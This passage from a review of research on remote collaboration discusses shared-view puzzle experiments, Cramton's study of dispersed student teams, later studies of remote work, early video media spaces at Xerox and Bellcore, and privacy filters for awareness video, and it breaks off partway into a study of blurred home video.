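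The experimenters tested 32 pairs. To disrupt grounding, they flipped the helper's picture of the puzzle in half the trials and turned it by 45, 90 or 135 degrees, so "left" no longer meant the same thing to both partners. They did the same to the picture of the finished pattern, so the helper could still compare the two and see whether a block was in the right place.

Pairs took more than twice as long with the turned picture. Helpers fell back on vague directions such as "circle round back the other way", and one said "keep going" seven times in a row as a block moved. In some trials, the helper saw only snapshots that the worker chose to send. A continuous picture helped much more when the view was turned, presumably because the helper could correct a misunderstood direction while the worker was still moving the block. Workers limited to snapshots tried to compensate for the turned view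 by sending about 12 per puzzle instead of 5.

The experimenters restricted the helpers' view to disrupt situation awareness. The helpers in 24 pairs saw the whole arrangement, a window the size of four blocks, a window the size of one block, or nothing. A one-block window lets the helper check that the worker has picked up the right tartan block, but not follow the progress of the whole puzzle. Average times were 54.5 seconds with the full view, 59.1 with the larger window, 67.6 with the smaller one and 92.4 with no view.

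The experimenters also counted two kinds of expression in the transcripts. Phrases about position, such as "to the right of it", depend on partners sharing a way to describe the space. Status remarks, such as "ok, done" or "ready for the next one?", tell a partner what a good view would have shown.

| Change to the helper's picture | Seconds per puzzle | Phrases about position | Status remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
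| Turned to a different angle | 37.1 → 85.9 | Fewer | No significant change |
| Narrowed from everything to one block | 54.5 → 67.6 | No significant change | More |

These opposite patterns are the best evidence that a shared view separately helps partners describe the puzzle and keep track of progress. When partners saw the puzzle from different angles, they lost some of their vocabulary but did not need to say more about progress. When the helper saw too little of the puzzle, they kept that vocabulary but had to update each other aloud. One helper with a small window asked the worker to "pan across" the whole puzzle before agreeing that it looked right.

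The case is stronger for grounding than for situation awareness. Shrinking the window slowed pairs more on tartan puzzles than on plain ones, whereas it should have slowed both equally if it had only made progress harder to follow. Gergle and colleagues accept that the smaller window probably also made it harder for pairs to agree on where a block should go. The lack of a significant change in a sample of transcripts also does not prove that nothing changed.

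Phrases about position, such as "next to the red one", are also an awkward measure. In 2004, the same researchers treated them as a laborious substitute for "that one" and expected a good view to make them rarer. In 2013, they treated them as efficient and took a fall in their use as a sign of trouble. Both readings make sense, since such phrases are longer than "that one" but clearer than "around there". A count of them therefore cannot show by itself how well two people understand each other. Completion times are harder to interpret in opposite ways.

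The times also roughly indicate which function mattered more. A window showing a single block saved about 25 seconds compared with no view, and expanding it to the whole puzzle saved another 13. Gergle and colleagues take this to mean that grounding mattered more in their task, though even the small window gave the helper some idea of progress. The balance should differ in other tasks. Air traffic controllers already have a standard vocabulary, so they mainly need to see the state of the traffic, while an architect explaining a model to a client may benefit more from a way to point at it.

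### From puzzles to longer work

All of these experiments involved pairs of people paying attention at the same time. A puzzle took about a minute and a bicycle repair usually less than 15 minutes, so partners had little time to build the sort of history that the Underground staff relied on. Gergle and colleagues argue that larger jobs, such as repairing a transformer by remote instruction, consist of the same steps of identifying an object and then positioning it, which is a good reason to expect the findings about pointing and naming to carry over. The argument applies less to work in which the helper looks away for an hour or several people give instructions at once.

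The puzzles were also unusually easy to check. The helper always had a picture of the correct answer beside the worker's arrangement, so a misplaced block was obvious if the helper could see it. Someone guiding a real repair may see every movement and still not recognize a mistake.

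## Thirteen student teams: working from different information without knowing it

In the puzzle experiments, a helper who could see the blocks usually caught a misunderstanding within seconds. When people work together for weeks by email, a misunderstanding can last for most of the project, and they may blame each other for its effects. Cramton traced how this happened in thirteen teams of graduate students, each spread across three universities.

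### Reconstructing what each person knew

The teams took part in a teaching project involving nine universities on three continents. Each team had two members from George Mason University in Virginia, where Cramton taught, two from Texas Christian University, and two from a university in Canada, Australia or Portugal. They had seven weeks to think of a business that would use the internet, write a plan for it, and prepare either a presentation for investors or an online storefront. They could use email, text chat, an online voting tool, fax and telephone, but they paid for their own calls and had no video link or chance to travel.

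Of the project's 45 teams, these thirteen were the ones with George Mason students. The records consisted of 1,649 emails, printouts of most of the chats, and 26 papers in which the George Mason students analysed one or two important events in their team's history. Students at both American universities handed in their emails, so Cramton could use each set to find messages missing from the other.

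She then picked out episodes of conflict, frustration or confusion and worked out what each person involved had known at the time. To do this, she put the messages in order across time zones and checked whom each sender had addressed and whether the addresses were right. She compared the result with what the students later wrote about the same events.

The records sometimes contradicted people's memories. Anna, a George Mason student in Team 18, believed she had emailed her remote teammates that she and George, her local partner, would be away for three days during spring break. Cramton could find no such message. With a deadline approaching and no word from either of them, the exasperated Texans asked the Canadians, "Is it true that Anna and George have spring break now???" An interviewer who spoke only to Anna would have heard that her teammates had ignored a warning.

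### Five ways of losing track

Cramton sorted the problems into five types, all of them failures of mutual knowledge, and judged how serious each was in each team.

| Problem | Teams where serious | Teams with some | Teams with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context not communicated or remembered | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Information unevenly distributed | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Differences in what seemed important | 3 | 6 | 4 |
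| Differences in speed of access | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Uncertainty about what silence meant | 6 | 7 | 0 |

A dispute in Team 26 shows how people can misunderstand each other when they don't explain their own circumstances. The Texas Christian pair kept asking for an online chat, and the George Mason pair refused because they thought a phone call would be more efficient. Texas Christian was grading its students partly on their use of chat tools, and George Mason was not. Nobody mentioned this, and the George Mason students thought to the end that their partners simply liked chatting online.

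Even when people explained their circumstances, their partners could forget. A member of Team 6 told the others that she would be away over spring break, but they kept sending her requests for immediate action while she was gone. Cramton connects this with experiments by the psychologist Garold Stasser and colleagues, who found that groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows. A fact that only one person knows, such as her university's holiday dates, is less likely to come up, and if it does, the others are less likely to take it in.

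Uneven distribution of information was the most frequent serious problem of the five. In Team 30, Paul's mailing list left out his teammate Don and included a stranger from another team, who never told him about the mistake. Paul thought he had written to the whole team six times. He spent several hours looking into chat sites and proposed one, then was astonished when Don proposed a different one within hours. He wrote to check Don's address, and took offence when Don did not reply. Don had received none of the six emails, so it looked to him as if Paul had contributed nothing and was now asking whether he had the right address.

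Paul eventually found the mistake, corrected the list and offered to send Don the old messages. Yet in his analysis paper he still described the episode as a power struggle in which Don had deliberately ignored his work. He had not revisited the conclusions he drew before finding the mistake.

Other people could have cleared up some of these errors but did not. In Team 37, a Canadian student was the second person to introduce herself, but neither George Mason student ever acknowledged her email. At least one of the Texans received it but said nothing when the George Mason pair complained that the Canadians had not been in touch. Only Team 6 had no problem of this type. Its members had recognised the risk early and worked hard to send everyone the same information.

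The third problem arose when people received the same message but considered different parts of it important. After the spring break episode, Anna wanted to make peace. She later recalled writing that there were misunderstandings to clear up. Her email did mention a "communications lapse", but she asked for a chat to "discuss certain aspects from the home page". The chat never took place. If they had been talking in person, the others might have understood from her tone what she really wanted to discuss.

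Partners also received information at different speeds. Some could read email at any hour, while others had to get to a computer lab. In Team 5's chats, an American noticed that the two members in Australia always seemed to be 25 minutes behind the discussion, and suggested that the connection was slow. If so, the Americans saw their partners return to subjects the Americans had finished discussing, and the partners in Australia saw their remarks followed by unrelated comments, as if nobody had read them. Cramton found the explanation credible but could not confirm it. Twenty-five minutes is a long delay even for the internet of the 1990s. The members in Australia were exchange students from Asia, so reading and typing in a second language may also have slowed them down.

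### What silence meant

Only one of the five problems, interpreting a partner's silence, affected every team. At one time or another, silence meant that the person agreed, strongly disagreed, did not care, was out of town, was busy, had technical trouble, had not noticed the question, had not realised that it needed an answer, or did not know how to raise a sensitive issue.

In the puzzle experiments, helpers could interpret a worker's silence by watching the blocks move. The students had nothing comparable, and they tended to interpret a partner's silence in whatever way suited their plans or suspicions.

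In Team 11, Lisa in Portugal suggested an idea for the business. The Americans discussed it by email without copying her in, and agreed that it was creative but too complex for the time they had. Lisa saw only an electronic vote that went against her. When others began volunteering to write parts of the plan, the Portuguese pair said nothing. The Americans took this as consent at first, then began to wonder whether it was, and finally asked. The Portuguese replied that "you had decided everything" and that they knew nothing about the chosen idea. The Americans had also been silent toward the Portuguese, but probably did not notice because they had been busy discussing Lisa's proposal among themselves.

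A mistake about the time difference caused similar trouble in Team 21. The American partners thought Portugal was six hours ahead when it was five, so the Portuguese turned up for chats at the hour they had been given and found nobody there. This went on for two weeks and four chats. One member blamed the missed meetings and unanswered emails on his partners' "unwillingness to work".

Students asked for replies in ways that made silence more likely. They ended messages with "any thoughts" or "hope to hear from you soon", then resented anyone who did not answer. A member of Team 5 admitted expecting every teammate to reply each time. But when a question is addressed to five people, none of them has a particular reason to respond, and a reader with nothing to add may not realise that the writer is waiting.

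### From missing information to hostile camps

In seven of the thirteen teams, conflict escalated until hostile coalitions formed. In five of those seven, members at two sites complained about the pair at the third, and in some cases refused to send the pair parts of the team's work or to include the pair's names on the finished product. The other two had shifting alliances.

Cramton argues that this began with circumstances that partners could not see. A student who hears nothing for days, and does not know about a holiday or a distant computer lab, may easily conclude that a partner is lazy or rude. Psychologists call this a personal attribution, as opposed to a situational attribution, which would explain the silence by circumstances. Earlier experiments had found that people tend to make personal attributions when they know little about someone's situation or have a lot on their minds.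 Both conditions probably applied to the students, who were trying to keep track of three sites with different calendars and had incomplete records of who had told whom what.

They then extended the blame from individuals to whole sites, describing distant pairs as "lackadaisical" or "aggressive". Once people saw a pair as the problem, they tended to send it less information, which made its behaviour harder to understand and gave the others more to complain about. A prompt reply might have corrected the mistake, but replies were slow, and suspicion grew while people waited. Cramton compares the students to someone in a shower who keeps turning up the hot water because the temperature is slow to change, until the water is too hot.

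Her argument about blame draws on experiments that the communication theorist Rolv Blakar and his colleagues ran with pairs of family members. One person had a city map with a route marked by arrows and described the route so that the other could follow it on a second map. Neither knew that the maps differed in ways that made the task impossible. Eventually the directions stopped making sense, and the experimenters studied how the pair explained the difficulty.

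Some people blamed themselves or each other. "You give damned bad explanations!" one said. Others began to doubt the maps. Blakar and his colleagues suggested that attributing the problem to the situation generally led to better solutions because it made people reconsider how they were communicating, while destructive blame made them stop cooperating.

Like the student teams, Paul and Don had different information and did not know it. But in the experiments the maps really were the problem, so anyone who suspected the maps was right. A student who has not answered for a week may be on holiday, or may be leaving the work to others. A charitable explanation can be wrong, although looking for circumstances before blaming someone usually does little harm.

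### How far the thirteen teams support the argument

Team 26 is the most encouraging case. Early on, four of its members voted for a project idea that the George Mason pair had never received, while the pair's own proposal bounced. Both George Mason students were irritated, but one wrote that some initial confusion "is to be expected in virtual teams". The team stayed courteous, formed no hostile coalition, and earned the second-highest average grade. Cramton concludes that both the number of problems and how people interpreted them mattered.

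Paul's case doesn't fit the cycle as well. He blamed Don personally and kept blaming him after learning about the mailing list, yet Team 30 formed no hostile coalition and averaged 93. Cramton counts it among the teams that tended to give partners the benefit of the doubt. One person's resentment evidently does not always set off the rest of the cycle. The students also wrote their papers after the project had ended, so in some teams the harsh judgements may have resulted from the quarrels rather than caused them.

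Cramton also found no clear relationship between the severity of a team's problems and its grades. Team 11 had serious trouble with all five problems and still averaged 91, the fourth-highest result, while Teams 18 and 37 had only two serious problems each and averaged 83. Cramton thought that the problems did more damage to relationships than to the work.

The grades were a crude measure, though. Team averages ranged only from 82 to 97.5, and the two instructors' grades for Team 5 differed by 16 points. A team could also get a good grade after its members fell out. In one of the better-graded teams, students at two sites planned to finish the project as a group of four, which would have protected the grade but ended the collaboration with the third pair.

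One pattern in the table of cases fits the argument. All three teams with serious differences in speed of access were among the four with the most coalition activity, and a pair that always hears things late would be easy to blame. But with thirteen teams and so many possible comparisons, the pattern could easily be chance, and the same researcher judged both the delays and the coalitions.

Cramton derived her five categories and causal model from the same thirteen cases she used to check them. She also compared her impressions with a research assistant's and with the students' papers, but the assistant had been on one of the teams, and all 26 papers came from George Mason. The resentments of students at the other sites are visible mainly in their emails.

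The students' circumstances may also have exaggerated the conflict. They worked in local pairs who knew each other, had little reason to expect to work with their distant partners again, and could not meet them. Employees with a travel budget and a shared manager might settle such disputes sooner. Students who see each other every week also argue about who is doing the work, and the study had no teams working in one place, so it cannot show how much of the conflict came from distance.

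### Later studies of dispersed teams

In *Situation Invisibility and Attribution in Distributed Collaborations* (2007), Cramton, Orvis and Wilson compared people working apart with people working in one place. They found that people were more inclined to attribute a partner's behaviour to character when that partner was elsewhere. This supports the first part of the argument, that distance encourages personal blame.

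Field studies disagreed about whether distance leads to more conflict overall. In *Conflict and Shared Identity in Geographically Distributed Teams*, Mortensen and Hinds studied 24 product development teams and found no general difference between dispersed teams and those in one place. A sense of belonging to the same team was associated with less conflict over the work, but only in the dispersed teams.

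In *Understanding Conflict in Geographically Distributed Teams* (Hinds and Mortensen, 2005), the same two researchers surveyed 43 teams at a large multinational company, 22 with all their members in one place and 21 dispersed. This time the dispersed teams reported more conflict, both over the work and between people. The difference in conflict over the work was smaller where members had more shared context, meaning the same information, tools and ways of working. The difference in both kinds of conflict was smaller where members often communicated spontaneously.

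The finding about shared context fits Cramton's argument, and it comes from employees instead of students. Unplanned conversation could help because people mention things in passing that they wouldn't think to put in an email, such as a holiday or an awkward grading rule. But a survey of this kind cannot rule out the reverse, that people chat more with colleagues they already get on with.

Some dispersed teams find ways to work around the problem. In *Navigating the mutual knowledge problem*, Koppman and Gupta (2014) used archives and interviews covering ten months to compare two matched product development teams, one working side by side in the United States and the other split between the United States and India. Members of the split team changed how they used their knowledge management systems and communication tools, and used their different working hours and tasks to help solve problems.

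The workers themselves developed these practices, which did not depend on shared values or a shared identity. This is encouraging for teams that have neither, although a comparison of two teams cannot show how often such adaptation succeeds. The students also had only seven weeks, and some sent no messages for up to the first three.

The timing of replies may matter as much as the number. *"Bursty" Communication Can Help Remote Teams Thrive*, in Behavioral Scientist, recommends answering quickly when a colleague cannot continue without a reply. This starts a rapid exchange, so people can work through a problem while they are all thinking about it. A quick answer also leaves less time for anyone to invent an explanation for the silence. Replying quickly is hardest for teams spread across distant time zones.

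### Remote work since 2020

The pandemic made it possible to study remote work on a far larger scale. In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, Yang, Holtz and colleagues analysed the emails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States during the first half of 2020. Some had worked remotely before the pandemic, which helped the researchers separate the effects of company-wide remote work from the pandemic's other effects.

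The company's network of contacts became more divided into separate groups, and employees spent less time talking in real time. TechSpot reported that the time they spent collaborating with other groups fell by about 25%. Cramton would expect information to become unevenly distributed in conditions like these. But records of who contacted whom do not show whether people misunderstood each other, and the study covered only the first months of an abrupt change.

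*The Value of One Office Day a Month* (2026) gives firmer evidence about the effect of meeting in person. In this randomised trial, a multinational company assigned 248 customer-service employees either to stay fully remote or to work from the office together one day a month. After nine months, those with office days were handling 7.8% more calls per hour. They also spent 36 more minutes communicating with colleagues in the week after an office day, and were more likely to report getting feedback from their managers.

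So occasional meetings can increase communication even after everyone has gone home, though the student teams never had the chance to try them. But handling customers' calls requires much less joint work than writing a business plan, and calls per hour is a poor measure of whether colleagues understand each other's circumstances.

Remote workers often report few problems. *Forget RTO* (Fore, 2026) describes a study of 7,700 employees that found the highest well-being among fully remote workers and little evidence that they felt less connected to colleagues. These findings do not rule out the failures that Cramton described, since Paul felt sure he was in touch with his whole team while one member was receiving nothing from him.

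Interviews can reveal some of what surveys miss. *Productivity and Collaboration in Hybrid Agile Teams* (2026) reports on interviews with members of software teams in which some people work in the office and others at home. They described small decisions and quick clarifications made in the office that never reached the people at home. Regular team meetings helped, as long as people trusted each other enough to speak openly. But someone has to remember to bring up such a decision at the meeting, and two colleagues who settled a detail at a desk may not think it worth mentioning.

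## Media spaces: offices joined by permanent video

Cramton's students had no video link and could not run into their distant partners by chance. In the mid-1980s, researchers at Xerox had already tried to give a dispersed group such chance encounters by leaving cameras and monitors on all day. A media space is a network of continuously available audio and video links between offices and common areas.

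A media space can show who is around, who is talking to whom and whether this is a good moment to interrupt. It offers less workspace awareness, because a view of a colleague's office doesn't usually include the page on their desk.

### Palo Alto and Portland

*Media Spaces* (Bly, Harrison and Irwin, 1993) describes a video link at a laboratory of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which had staff at two sites 800 miles apart, in California and in Portland, Oregon. In September 1985, the lab put a camera, a monitor and a speakerphone in the common area at each site. It wanted the equipment for meetings, but the compressed video ran on a dedicated line that nobody had any reason to switch off between meetings, and the phone line for the sound also stayed open all day. People crossing the common area began to meet colleagues from the other site by chance over the link, and at first these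 encounters were its main use.

The lab then equipped individual offices, eight in Palo Alto and six in Portland, and added computer-controlled switches that let people select which camera to watch. The software did not restrict who could watch or notify people when someone was watching them. People controlled their visibility by hand, pointing the camera at themselves, at a poster or out of the window, or putting the lens cap on. Most kept the camera pointed at themselves and the microphone off until they needed it.

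People often watched the other site's common area from their desks. It usually looked empty, but a minute or two rarely passed without some sound of activity. *Evaluating Video as a Technology for Informal Communication* (Fish, Kraut and colleagues, 1992) reports that short, casual "drop-in" conversations made up more than 70% of the communication between the two sites, and that most would not have happened without the link.

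The link carried sound in only one direction at a time, which made it hard to interrupt. The two groups also shared a single sound and video channel, so nobody could have a side conversation with someone at the other site. At the joint Christmas party, charades went well, but people could not mingle across the link. Colleagues who wanted to discuss a drawing could point a camera at it, but they were never satisfied with just showing it and wanted to work on it together.

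The link ran until the Portland lab closed at the start of 1988. Bly and colleagues considered it a success, partly because people regularly referred to everyone at both sites as "we". But its 20 or so users already worked together and had built the system themselves, and the lab encouraged each of them to visit the other site twice a year. It is hard to say how much the link contributed to their sense of being one lab, because there was no comparable group that travelled but had no video. Fish and colleagues were more reserved, writing that the link seemed adequate to support a shared context and culture, "but just barely".

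### Imitating a hallway at Bellcore

Bellcore, the research company of the American regional telephone companies, linked two of its public areas with large projected screens in a system called VideoWindow. People had unplanned conversations over it, but seeing someone on the screen was less likely to lead to one than seeing them in person.

In *Your Place or Mine?*, Dourish, Adler and colleagues (1996) suggest why the Portland link worked better than VideoWindow. Its users had work in common, and their offices opened onto the areas the cameras showed. They could also pick up and move the small cameras, so they came to regard the equipment as theirs. VideoWindow's users had little opportunity to touch its specially built camera and carefully aligned projectors. The explanation is plausible, but the two links differed in so many ways that it is impossible to tell which differences mattered.

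Bellcore's other system, Cruiser, put video in individual offices and was meant to imitate a walk down a hallway. In the summer of 1990, Fish and colleagues gave it for four weeks to 23 people who worked on two floors of the same large facility. Eleven were student interns and twelve were the senior researchers supervising them, all chosen at random from volunteers.

A user placed a call, or "cruise", by typing a command. Sound and video opened immediately in both offices, without the other person answering, and closed after about three seconds unless either person typed "visit". A user who gave no name was connected to a random colleague. In an "autocruise", the software started a call between two users at a random moment. A "glance" opened only the picture, for about a second. Users could make themselves unavailable, and Bellcore assured them that they could see and hear anyone who could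 see and hear them.

| Type of call | Attempts | Continued as a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise to one named person | 1,015 | 54% |
| Cruise to a random person | 67 | 18% |
| Autocruise | 236 | 3% |

The comparison is a little unfair to autocruises, because one succeeded only if two people were in their offices, noticed the call and wanted to talk to each other just then, whereas someone who places a call is at least present and has something to say. The 3% also leaves out greetings exchanged before the connection closed. But users did dislike autocruises, and 40% mentioned them when interviewers asked what they liked least about the system.

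Fish and colleagues thought that Cruiser gave people no way to ease into a conversation. One user complained, "There is no half way with CRUISER." In a hallway, someone can see from a distance that a colleague is busy, and either of them can avoid talking by not catching the other's eye, without rejecting the other. On Cruiser, a face suddenly filled the screen, already at speaking distance, and letting the connection lapse felt like a snub.

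When conversations did start, they were short. Users estimated that a recent Cruiser conversation had lasted about 4 minutes on average, and a recent face-to-face conversation with the same partner about 36 minutes. They said they had solved problems in 48% of the Cruiser conversations and 86% of the face-to-face ones. About 90% of users mentioned that they could not share the things they were working on. One supervisor happened to call a student who was stuck on a computer program. They talked briefly, and then the supervisor walked to the student's office so that they could look at the code together.

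That supervisor could walk over, so the trial may understate how useful the link would be to people in different cities. But a supervisor in another city still could not have seen the code over the link and would have had to ask about it, as the bicycle experts without video had to ask about the repair.

Cruiser succeeded in some respects. Five of the 23 users had largely given up by the second week, but the others placed four or five calls per working day, about as many as people typically make by telephone. They also found their own uses for it. Some interns and supervisors left their offices connected for hours and worked separately, with an occasional question. Others connected to an empty office and worked until its owner came back, which Fish and colleagues called an "ambush". Most calls, though, were quick questions and status checks, and the researchers concluded that people mainly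 used Cruiser as a telephone with pictures. *Video as a technology for informal communication* (Fish, Kraut and colleagues, 1993) reported some demand for such a service, with about 125 people using one of Bellcore's video telephone systems daily by 1993.

### From live video to still pictures

EuroPARC, a Xerox laboratory of about 30 people in Cambridge, England, offered video links to everyone who worked there, including administrative staff. Its system, RAVE, had several kinds of connection. A "glance" gave a one-way view of someone's office for a few seconds, while an "office-share" was a two-way link with sound that could stay open indefinitely. RAVE was in use for at least three years, but only a few people kept an office-share open for long. When people weren't using their monitors for anything else, many liked to leave them showing a common area, where they could see colleagues fetching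 coffee or gathering for a meeting.

That habit suggested that people could benefit from seeing their colleagues even without being able to talk to them over the same link. Portholes, which connected EuroPARC with PARC, replaced live video with small still pictures of offices and common areas. The pictures were updated every few minutes and could be sent over the labs' existing computer network. Every user could see all the pictures and click on one to email the person in it.

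Portholes had 15 users, eight in Cambridge and seven in Palo Alto. After about four months of regular use, its designers asked them all to track their use for three days. Eleven replied, and ten of them had used it at least a few times a day. They used it to check whether a colleague was in before walking down the hall or phoning.

Colleagues in Cambridge and Palo Alto also learned something of each other's lives. People in Cambridge could follow a Palo Alto colleague's progress on his dissertation from the nights he spent in his office. One Saturday, someone working in Palo Alto noticed that a colleague in Cambridge had come in late and emailed to say so, and the colleague was glad not to be completely alone. The sites were eight hours apart, so their normal working days barely overlapped and a live link would have shown many empty rooms. Pictures a few minutes old were enough to keep colleagues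 aware of each other, though not to hold a conversation.

Some users complained that the pictures took up too much of the screen, that it was hard to tell when they were taken, or that nothing much happened in them. The designers believed that informal communication between the sites had increased, but their evidence was anecdotal, and they were users themselves.

### Why a glance lost its force

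In the London Underground study, *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, much depended on what the controller and assistant could see of each other. The same researchers, Heath and Luff (1992), turned to video in *Media space and communicative asymmetries*, drawing mainly on recordings of pairs of colleagues whose offices had been linked for a few weeks. They found that a gesture or look that would ordinarily help to manage a conversation often had little effect on the person at the other end.

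The asymmetry in the title is between what one person does and what the other perceives. Someone who turns towards a colleague in the same room can expect the colleague to notice, even out of the corner of an eye. On a monitor, the turn is a small movement in a small, flat picture, and the person turning cannot see how slight it looks. One of the pairs had put their cameras and monitors behind them, so neither could see the other while working, and they had great difficulty getting each other's attention.

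The information assistant's glances would probably not have worked over such a link, because a camera trained on the assistant's head and shoulders would have shown them looking back and forth at things outside the picture.

Pointing went wrong for a similar reason. Dourish and colleagues describe someone who asked her partner, over a video link, how to get to a nearby shop. The partner pointed out the route as if she were sitting where the monitor was, facing the same way as the screen. In her own office she was facing a different way, so the gestures misled her.

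In an earlier paper, Heath and Luff argued that such asymmetries might help with some kinds of joint work. They may be right, at least for links that stay open all day. A colleague who keeps looking up is easier to ignore on a monitor than in the room, and that may make permanent company bearable.

### What changes after several years

Paul Dourish, Annette Adler, Victoria Bellotti and Austin Henderson thought that studies lasting a few weeks missed what people learn from living with a video link. Dourish and Bellotti shared an office by video at EuroPARC for more than three years, and Adler and Henderson did so at PARC for almost two.

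The clearest change was in eye contact. Since the camera sat above or beside the monitor, anyone watching a partner's face appeared to be looking elsewhere. After two or three months, Bellotti and Dourish noticed that they had both started to look into the camera while listening, so that the speaker would feel looked at. They later stopped, and by then each could tell from the angle of the other's gaze when they were being watched on the monitor. The speaker still needed evidence of attention, as Clark and Brennan would expect, but had learned to recognise it in a different form.

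They got better at pointing, too. One of them, knowing how his image appeared in his partner's office, managed to make it point to a document she had mislaid on her desk. And because they left the sound on, they could ask each other how to spell a word or who had written a paper without even looking up. (Heath and Luff's pairs had to pick up a telephone or press a pedal to talk. Some of the contrast between the two studies may therefore be due to the sound and not to the extra years.)

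The links affected the neighbours as well. Colleagues would walk into one office to speak to the person in the other, and Bellotti and Dourish once returned from a meeting to find two people using their link to talk to each other. A visitor who had come to see Bellotti heard voices in her office, assumed she was in a meeting and went away. Adler and Henderson's link carried the noise of the aerobics classes at PARC's fitness centre. Bellotti eventually turned her office around so that Dourish could see through her door into the corridor.

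These are the recollections of four people who studied media spaces professionally and liked them enough to keep a link open for years, and Dourish and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They asked four other laboratories about long-running links and learned of six, none of which combined sound, private offices and several years of use. Much of what a pair learns also depends on how their two rooms are arranged, and is of little use when one partner changes offices. Still, the changes in gaze and pointing show that some of the problems Heath and Luff recorded were due to inexperience. But the habits mostly helped with conversation, and didn't let either partner see the other's computer screen.

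### What became of the idea

Heath, Luff and Sellen (1995) concluded in *From Video-mediated Communication to Technologies for Collaboration* that the virtual workplace had "failed to achieve its early promise". They blamed a narrow idea of what working together involves. Designers had concentrated on letting people see each other, while people at work spend much of their time looking at documents and screens and at what others are doing with them. In later prototypes that showed more of the remote room or put everyone in a virtual world, people still had trouble making sense of each other's simplest actions.

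Other designers tried to make contact less abrupt. Obata et al. (1999), in *Video Communication System that Facilitates Informal Communication among Distributed Offices*, used a classification of the distances between people. Far apart, two acquaintances can recognise each other without a greeting. Closer, they usually greet each other. Closer still, they can start a conversation but don't have to, and at the closest distance they must. Cruiser put callers at the closest distance immediately, whereas Obata et al. wanted people to be able to approach gradually.

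Researchers continued to link public areas, and *Linking Public Spaces* (Jancke, Venolia and colleagues, 2000) describes connecting three at Microsoft with constant video and sound. Employees decorated the spaces, and a vocal minority objected on privacy grounds. *Social Catalysts*, a 2004 dissertation, found that video walls in lobbies and kitchens had not met expectations. The problems it mentions include privacy, the difficulty of telling where people were looking, and the fear of seeming too sociable at work. People might well have that fear in a lobby, where a manager may walk past, but the PARC lab had treated sociability as part of its work.

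The video calls that became routine during the pandemic are closer to Bellcore's telephone with pictures than to the Portland link, because someone has to start them and they end. King's College London's *Media Space and Video-mediated Interaction* points out that Zoom, Teams and Skype concentrate on faces and offer little access to objects at the other end. Virtual offices such as Gather, which launched in 2020, are closer to the original idea. Colleagues in Gather move small figures around a map of an office, and can see and hear each other when their figures are near enough. This allows the gradual approach that Cruiser lacked, because people can see someone coming and can move on without snubbing them. But a figure's position at a desk doesn't show whether the person is writing, reading or out at lunch.

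## Blurred video and busy signals: the cost of being visible

A camera could show what a colleague in a virtual office is doing, but it would also show what she eats and who visits her, and it would add another moving picture to her colleagues' screens. *Techniques for Addressing Fundamental Privacy and Disruption Tradeoffs in Awareness Support Systems* (Hudson and Smith, 1996) describes these problems as two trade-offs. Sending more information out of a person's office helps her colleagues keep track of her but reduces her privacy. Colleagues who receive more of this information know more about her but are more distracted from their own work.

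Hudson and Smith thought that designers could not eliminate either trade-off but could make both less severe by choosing exactly which facts to send. They built four systems to show how.

### Sending less than the camera sees

The first system, the shadow view, was meant for people working at home. Hudson sometimes got out of bed to fix a bug, and his colleagues didn't need to see live video of that. The software stores a photograph of the empty room and compares each new camera frame with the one before. Wherever something has moved, it darkens a small square of the stored photograph. The square then gradually fades back to the original image. Colleagues see a smudge at the desk, or a trail from the door to the chair, but no faces, clothes or papers. Only the positions of the squares leave the computer, so nobody can intercept the video.

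The squares may still have been too small, since an outstretched arm showed up as a vaguely arm-shaped patch. The shadow view also hides some things colleagues would want to know. *The Effects of Filtered Video on Awareness and Privacy* (Boyle, Edwards and Greenberg, 2000) cites a test of several filters in which viewers recognised what people were doing more than 90% of the time with every filter except the shadow view.

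Hudson and Smith considered an open microphone even more intrusive than a camera, because people constantly say things that they intend only for certain listeners. Their second system takes a sample of someone's speech, cuts out the silences and layers the sample over itself many times, until it sounds like a crowd of people with the same voice. Whenever that person talks, colleagues hear a quiet, muffled murmur that rises and falls with the live voice. It contains no words, but in a small pilot test listeners could usually tell who was speaking. On the London Underground, the information assistant could have learned from such a murmur that the controller was on the phone, but not which train was late.

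The other two systems were meant to save the viewer's attention. One packs small portraits into a group photograph, with close collaborators in the front row, and shows each person only while they are at work. More than a hundred faces fit into a fairly small picture. The other, called "When did Keith leave?", keeps five still pictures from moments when the view of someone's office changed a lot. A colleague who finds an empty chair can look back to see when its occupant left and whether he took his coat. Hudson and Smith warned that this system does not protect privacy. It saves colleagues from watching the office by recording when the occupant comes and goes.

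They used an early version for some time in 1995, when they were several thousand miles apart, and found that it kept them from repeatedly missing each other's calls. Apart from such anecdotes and the pilot test of the murmur, they gave no evidence of how well the systems worked.

### Blurring an office

Boyle and colleagues tested two simpler filters on 20 students. A blur filter replaces each point in the picture with the average of the points around it, while a mosaic filter divides the picture into squares, each a single colour. Each student watched one of five ordinary office scenes, such as someone eating a snack or talking on the phone, through one of the filters. The picture started at level 1, where almost nothing was visible, and became clearer in steps until level 10, which had no filter.

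At each level, the students said what they could make out. At the end, they imagined being the main person in the scene and rated how well each level would protect their privacy.

| What viewers could tell | Blur level | Mosaic level |
|---|---|---|
| How many people were present | 3 | 5 |
| Roughly what the person was doing | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| How busy the person looked | 5 | 6 |
| Details of objects | 6 | 7–8 |
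| The person's gender | 6–7 | about 7 |
| **Highest level that still protected privacy** | **5** | **6** |

Blur at level 5 seemed to offer a workable compromise. Viewers could tell roughly what someone was doing and were willing to judge how busy that person was, but could not make out much detail. The mosaic left less room for error, because once viewers could recognise anything, a slightly clearer image let them recognise nearly everything. Nine of the ten students who had seen the blur said they would leave a blurred video link on all the time, compared with six of the ten who had seen the mosaic.

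The levels are a rough guide, because each combination of the five scenes and two filters had only about two viewers, and their answers varied widely. Boyle and colleagues called the balance precarious and expected people to be more sensitive about cameras at home.

### Blurring a home

Neustaedter, Greenberg and Boyle (2006) tested that expectation in *Blur Filtration Fails to Preserve Privacy for Home-Based Video Conferencing*. They asked 20 professionals, half of whom had worked from home, to imagine a video link to a close colleague who worked at home two days a week. The participants watched actors in five scenes: working at a computer, picking their nose, working without a shirt, kissing a partner, and undressing and changing clothes. The ten blur levels roughly matched those in the earlier study.

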